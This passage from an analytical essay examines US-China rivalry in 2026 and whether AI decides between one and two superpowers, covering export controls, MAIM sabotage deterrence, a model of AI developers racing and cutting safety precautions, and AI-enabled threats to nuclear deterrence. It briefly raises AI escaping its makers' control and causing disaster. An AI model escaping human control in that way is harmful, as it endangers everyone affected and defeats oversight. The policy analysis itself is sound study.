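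China's chances in such a war have improved. In March 1996, China fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area at little risk to itself. Lind now thinks the United States would have great difficulty using force effectively in East Asia during a war. But China's armed forces have not fought a battle since 1979 and have never tried anything as complicated as landing an army on a defended island.

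In Powell's model, this shift is dangerous even if nobody's aims have changed, because the risk of war depends on the gap between what a state holds and its chance of winning everything by force. China holds none of Taiwan. If its chance of taking the island was 10 percent in 1996 and is 40 percent now (again, invented figures), the risk of war in a dispute rises from 9 to 24 percent on Powell's assumptions. The weaker side in the model can lower that risk by giving up part of what it holds, but it is hard to see what part of its self-government Taiwan could give up without endangering the rest.

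### The summits of 2026

Lind expects two superpowers to be "hyper-vigilant" and "hyper-competitive", but American and Chinese leaders were friendlier in 2026 than that suggests. In 2025 they had fought a trade war, in which President Trump raised tariffs steeply and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. The United States backed down on tariffs, and a one-year truce took effect that November.

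As he left for Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters, "We're the two superpowers," according to PBS's *Watch live Trump and Xi hold meeting as China state visit begins*. Chinese leader Xi Jinping proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", and Trump agreed. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's proposal as an attempt to prolong the truce, gain time for China and get Washington to put pressure on Taiwan.

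Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, his first trip there in more than a decade, and called for regular dialogue between the two armed forces to prevent crises, as Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) reports. This was a welcome change, because China has tended to treat such talks as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when they are most useful. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China broke off several kinds of military talks for more than a year.

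The United States and the Soviet Union handled their rivalry better after 1962. In 1972, they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Keohane observes that the memory of narrowly avoiding nuclear war pushed them into such agreements, and that the United States and China have no such memory. Regular talks would help, but it would help more if the two countries made a habit of using them during disputes.

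The September visit settled almost nothing on the main disputes. David Sacks, an Asia specialist, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026) that the only clear winner was Atlanta's zoo, which is to receive two giant pandas. The two governments extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence.

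Trump and Xi left Taiwan unresolved. Xi asked the United States to keep opposing "Taiwan independence", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Sacks notes that the Chinese verb is closer to "persist", which implies that Trump had already changed American policy. The White House's summary did not mention Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026), and American officials said their policy had not changed.

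Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). In May he had warned that mishandling the issue could bring the two countries into conflict.

The calm of 2026 would not have fully reassured Waltz, who thought a lack of crises was a bad sign where interests conflict. Some of the calm came from the United States holding back a planned arms sale to Taiwan. Congress had approved about $14 billion of arms in January, including missiles and air defences, but in late November the package was still waiting for Trump's final approval. After the May summit he called it a "very good negotiating chip". If he approves the sale, the friendly tone may not last.

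### American force and Chinese restraint

If a second superpower makes the first more careful, American behaviour should have become more cautious as China grew stronger. There is little sign of this outside East Asia.

| Issue | What the United States did | What China did | Did China limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Joined Israel's 12-day war by striking nuclear sites, then began a longer war alongside Israel | Called for a ceasefire and reportedly promised not to send weapons | No |
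| Venezuela, January 2026 | Attacked the capital and captured the president | Condemned the attack | No |
| Trade, 2025 | Raised tariffs steeply | Restricted rare earths | Largely |
| Taiwan, 2026 | Delayed a $14 billion arms sale | Pressed for an end to such sales | So far |

Venezuela was a fairly clear test. China was the main buyer of Venezuela's oil and one of its largest creditors. A Chinese envoy had met its president, Nicolás Maduro, only hours before American forces seized him. China protested but did not retaliate.

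Iran mattered more to China. The Citizen's *Xi tells Trump that mishandling of Taiwan could spark conflict* reported in May that analysts doubted Xi would press Iran hard or stop supporting its armed forces, because Iran was useful to China as a counterweight to the United States. PBS's *Xi tells Trump U.S. and China could clash over Taiwan* reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, told Congress that Iran's military equipment was largely Russian and Chinese. China was something of a patron to Iran, but a very cautious one. CARNET's *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China* reported that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in April that Beijing had promised not to send Iran weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles. The American ambassador to China said that when Trump complained about Chinese help to Iran in September, Xi told him "that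 changes had been made".

If these American accounts are right, the United States limited China's help to Iran more than China limited the American war. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* that the war still had no end in sight on 19 November. China's help to Iran contrasts sharply with the Soviet Union's help to Egypt and Syria in October 1973.

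This supports Brooks and Wohlforth, who doubt that China can protect anyone far from home. Lind answers that the Soviet Union was also mainly a regional military power and could not have won an air battle over the Mediterranean. Soviet leaders still competed in the Middle East. China may have decided that it did not need to compete there, since a long war uses up American weapons and money that might otherwise go to East Asia. But the closure of the Strait of Hormuz hurt China too, which buys a great deal of oil from the Gulf. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much of China's caution came from weakness and how much from choice.

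China has had more success nearer home. Its control of rare earths gave it a way to hurt the United States without force, and its power around Taiwan gives American leaders a reason to avoid provoking it. Geo News contrasts Trump's speech to the United Nations in September, where he suggested he could "annihilate" Iran, with the warmth he showed Xi about two days later. A small state in Asia may already live in a two-power world, while one in Latin America or the Persian Gulf still has to deal with the United States much as Monteiro described, with no great power to protect it.

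### The countries in between

Rivalry between two superpowers can force smaller countries to take sides. In Kot's interview *Jennifer Lind*, Lind says that officials in South-East Asia often plead, "Please don't make us choose." The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, and Cambodia leans heavily towards China, but most governments in the region try to stay on good terms with both. Lind expects this to become harder. The superpowers are already competing for influence over small Pacific island states whose airfields and harbours would be useful in a war.

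Trade makes the choice harder than it was in the Cold War. The Soviet Union traded mostly within its own bloc, so American allies lost little by not trading with it. China is a leading trading partner of most American allies in Asia. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, argued in the 2023 debate that no government would stop dealing with China, however worried it was. He also thought American politics had become so unstable that America's friends could no longer trust it as they once had and would seek more independence. For example, when the United States left a Pacific trade agreement in 2017, Japan and the other members went ahead without it.

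China offers these countries another option, though a limited one. Yu (2026), in *America, China and the Evolving New World Order*, describes China as building networks of trade, technology and finance instead of military alliances. A government can join a Chinese-led bank without leaving an American alliance, but the bank cannot defend its country, as Venezuela found.

In 2026 many governments worried instead that the superpowers would get on too well. Taiwan has experience of this. In December 1978 the American ambassador woke its president, Chiang Ching-kuo, in the middle of the night to tell him that Washington was about to recognise the government in Beijing, a few hours before the public announcement. When Trump called the arms package a negotiating chip, American allies in Asia and some members of his own party feared that he might trade away support for Taiwan to get a better economic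 deal.

The meeting in Shenzhen added to these fears, because Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first three-way talks between the leaders of their countries. Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026) reported fears that the three might divide the world into spheres of influence. Their joint statement repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but according to Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026), it did not mention the war in Ukraine. China also avoided committing to three-way negotiations on nuclear weapons, which it considers unfair because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

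There is no evidence that the three leaders agreed on such a division. If they did, the superpowers would have fewer places to fight over and the risk of a nuclear war might fall, but the countries inside each sphere would lose much of their freedom, as Hungary and Guatemala did in the 1950s. Some might resist. If Japan and South Korea stopped trusting American promises, they could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, and China would then face two more nuclear-armed neighbours.

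Taiwan is still waiting for the missiles, but its government has kept its doubts about Washington mostly private. Asked in November about the delayed weapons, Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi said that the United States "very much understands our defense needs". He also said that China was putting more resources into its armed forces even though its economy was declining. If he is right about China, Taiwan faces the kind of opponent that worries Copeland.

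## Whether artificial intelligence changes the answer

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced computer chips, including those used to train the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, so a war over the island would also be a war over computing power. Some people who build or study AI think it could determine within a few years whether the world has one superpower or two, while economic growth takes decades to do so. They disagree, much as Waltz and Wohlforth did, about whether a single dominant power would be safe.

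### Amodei's two worlds

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and was cheaper to train. Many people concluded that American limits on chip sales to China had failed. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with that trend. He argued that companies spend such savings on stronger models, so the number of chips a country has still matters.

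Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that the world would be bipolar if China could get that many chips. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He wanted the unipolar world and thought export controls were the most important factor in whether it came about.

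Unlike Wohlforth, Amodei does not argue that a single leader keeps the peace. He doubts that two equals would stay equal, because China has a large industrial base and could put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI. Either of the worlds he describes might therefore end with one dominant power, and he would rather that power be a group of democracies than the Chinese Communist Party. Waltz distrusted unchecked power whoever held it, and Amodei says little in this essay about what would check the winner. In a longer essay a year later, he warned that democratic governments and AI companies could also abuse the technology, and called for firm limits on AI surveillance and propaganda at home.

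Amodei has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, questions whether a lead in AI would last, because weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and digital technology is easier to copy.

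How long a lead lasts depends on what the leader does with it. If the leader automates its AI research seven months before its rival does, and research then goes ten times as fast, the leader will have made almost six years of progress at the old pace by the time the rival catches up to automation. But the rival then speeds up too, so the gap stops growing, and it shrinks if research runs into limits. To make the lead permanent, the leader would probably have to use those seven months to disable the rival's AI programme or its weapons.

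### Threats of sabotage

A rival that sees such a gap coming has a reason to act before it opens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the United States should not try to build superintelligence first and keep it to itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. China would probably notice an American attempt, because the data centres are enormous and give off a lot of heat. It would fear American domination if the project succeeded and a disaster for everyone if the Americans lost control of the AI.

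The three expect each power to threaten to wreck any such project the other starts, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government might begin with secret sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres and finally attack other targets. To make this less dangerous, the three want the two powers to discuss what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities and find ways to verify what the other is doing.

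Their argument is close to Waltz's, since two powers watch each other and neither can let the other get far ahead. But unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliating after an attack, MAIM relies on attacking first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not encouraging, because the strikes of 2025 did not prevent a longer war in 2026.

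### Whether rivals would see and believe the threats

A threat to stop a rival's project works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better training method may matter as much and is much harder to see. DeepSeek's success, for example, surprised senior American officials. Washington might take alarm at chips that China had stockpiled for an ordinary cloud computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough.

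Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real bid occurs in one year out of 50. Spies notice nine out of ten real bids, but in one ordinary year out of ten they mistake normal work for a bid. Over 500 years they would notice 9 of the 10 real bids and raise 49 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real. In 1979 American officers could check a missile warning against their radars within minutes, but nobody has such a check for AI research.

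Hendrycks has suggested that fully automated AI research should trigger sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argues that this leaves very little time to react, and that companies will approach that point in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Sabotage may also cause only a delay, because a developer can restore an earlier copy of its model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. If a delay isn't enough to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world, its rival has to threaten much wider attacks. MIRI would rather set the trigger earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor.

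Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It may therefore decide to carry on and hope its project survives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep the AI from spreading to non-state groups but weak enough for a rival government to spy on the project and damage it. If both powers made their projects very hard to sabotage, missile attacks would be the only way left to stop them, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

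Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

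Governments will be tempted by sabotage whatever anyone recommends, but this is a better argument for inspections than for threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States better able to withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks, partly through measures modeled on those that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A country that could survive falling behind in AI would have less reason to attack preemptively. This would help if a lead in AI brought a large advantage that rivals could still withstand, but much less if superintelligence were as decisive as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

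### A race between two teams

AI could also cause a disaster without an attack, because its makers rushed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger. Each team has a random ability between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, the AI has an 80 percent chance of working properly and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A team that is completely hostile to its rivals also values their success at 0.

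Suppose there are two such teams, neither knows its own ability or the other's, and both choose a safety of 0.8. Each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. If one cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51 percent and its expected payoff rises to 0.51 × 0.79, or about 0.403. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each expects 0.25. Cutting to 0.49 would give a team 0.51 × 0.49, slightly less than 0.25, so they stop. The AI now causes a disaster half the time, and both teams are worse off than they were at 0.8.

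The danger rises if both teams know who is ahead. The weaker team could drop all its precautions, so the stronger team can keep its safety level no higher than the size of its lead without risking being overtaken. If the teams' abilities are picked at random between 0 and 1, the lead is one-third on average. The average safety level is then also one-third, and the risk of disaster is two-thirds. The table gives the risk for several versions of the model.

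| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two, completely hostile | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, each valuing the other's success at 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| Two, completely hostile, with abilities from 0 to 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| Five, completely hostile | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions. In the hostile cases with abilities between 0 and 1, one team is safer than two, and two are safer than five. Kupchan ranks worlds with one, two and several great powers in the same order. But two teams can also be fairly safe if they are less hostile to each other, or if their success depends more on ability than on haste.

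In this model, knowing more about rivals' work increases the danger, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to see more of it. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can only use what they learn to race. Two governments that used inspections to enforce a common limit might be safer if they knew more about each other's work.

A country can also contain several competing teams. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that in early December 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 65 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of AI ability, OpenAI's and Google's best models scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. If the model of competing teams is roughly right, Anthropic's precautions depend less on its 18-point lead over China than on its 3-point lead over other American companies. Keeping chips from China would therefore not produce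 a lone developer unless the American government merged or restrained the companies. Even a lone developer might fail to see which precautions it needed.

The model's largest omission is what the winner does with its power. It counts a working AI as a success for its owner and leaves out the countries outside the race. Suppose any winner has a 30 percent chance of using its AI to dominate everyone else, and this is as bad as a disaster. A lone developer then brings a 30 percent risk. Two hostile teams that don't know each other's ability bring a 65 percent risk: a 50 percent chance of an accident, plus a 30 percent chance of domination in the other half of cases. The race is still worse, since it also ends with a single winner. Fear of unchecked power therefore gives little reason to want a race, but good reason to want an outcome in which nobody wins outright. The model leaves out that outcome,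 which Hendrycks and his co-authors are trying to bring about.

### Finding the submarines

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that a nuclear first strike is "suicidal" as long as the other side can retaliate. A superpower with far better AI might hope to escape retaliation, and the world could then go from two superpowers to one without any fighting.

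In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. The attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the missile silos and shoot down any missiles that survived. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Lasers in space could find one as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. Pimpale thinks AI could do so much of the engineering that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to afford all this by the mid-2030s.

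Pimpale's main example is missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender can build interceptors faster than its rival can build missiles. But this example needs a hundredfold cut, and he predicts that AI will cut military costs about tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is unlikely if the rival's AI is only a few months behind.

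Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to doubt that AI will make such a strike possible soon. A mobile launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives. Small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even the narrow passages that submarines use would take very many sensors. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also finds much hype in this debate.

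A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. China has roughly 600 warheads and is heading for about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Suppose an attack destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads, China fired the remaining 30, and interceptors had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be only about 4 percent. With 1,500 warheads, the average would be seven or eight. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a desperate government could also use bombers or torpedoes, or smuggle a weapon into the attacker's country.

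Governments may act on the fear of a disarming strike long before anyone could carry one out. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons and rely more on launching when their sensors report an attack, which would make false alarms more dangerous. Horowitz thinks countries that doubt their ability to retaliate are the most likely to automate nuclear tasks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The promise is useful, but neither country can easily check that the other is keeping it. A lagging superpower would also have the motive for early war that Copeland describes.

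### The gap between American and Chinese models

By the research group Epoch AI's measure, every leading AI model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. China is behind but also has powerful AI, which matches neither of the worlds Amodei described.

For much of 2026 the gap seemed to be closing. Stanford University's annual report put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Analysts at Bloomberg put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, as *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the third-highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

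The gap looked much wider after Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder programming and research tasks and more unpublished questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version and was twelfth on the new one by December. 祁, who works in AI in China, thinks the new tests are more relevant because they measure whether a model can do long, difficult work on its own. He also suspects that American models have begun to help build their successors. If so, Amodei's argument about a lasting lead deserves more weight than it did in the summer, but a few months of results cannot show whether the lead will last.

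The United States is trying to widen the gap between American and Chinese AI. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

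A nine-month lead is small by Lind's measures of overall power, but it would matter a great deal if research sped up tenfold during those months. In the race model, a longer lead allows the leader to be more careful, though American companies may use it up competing with one another. A longer lead also gives China a stronger reason for sabotage. The less China can use chips made in Taiwan, the less it would lose if a war stopped the factories there.
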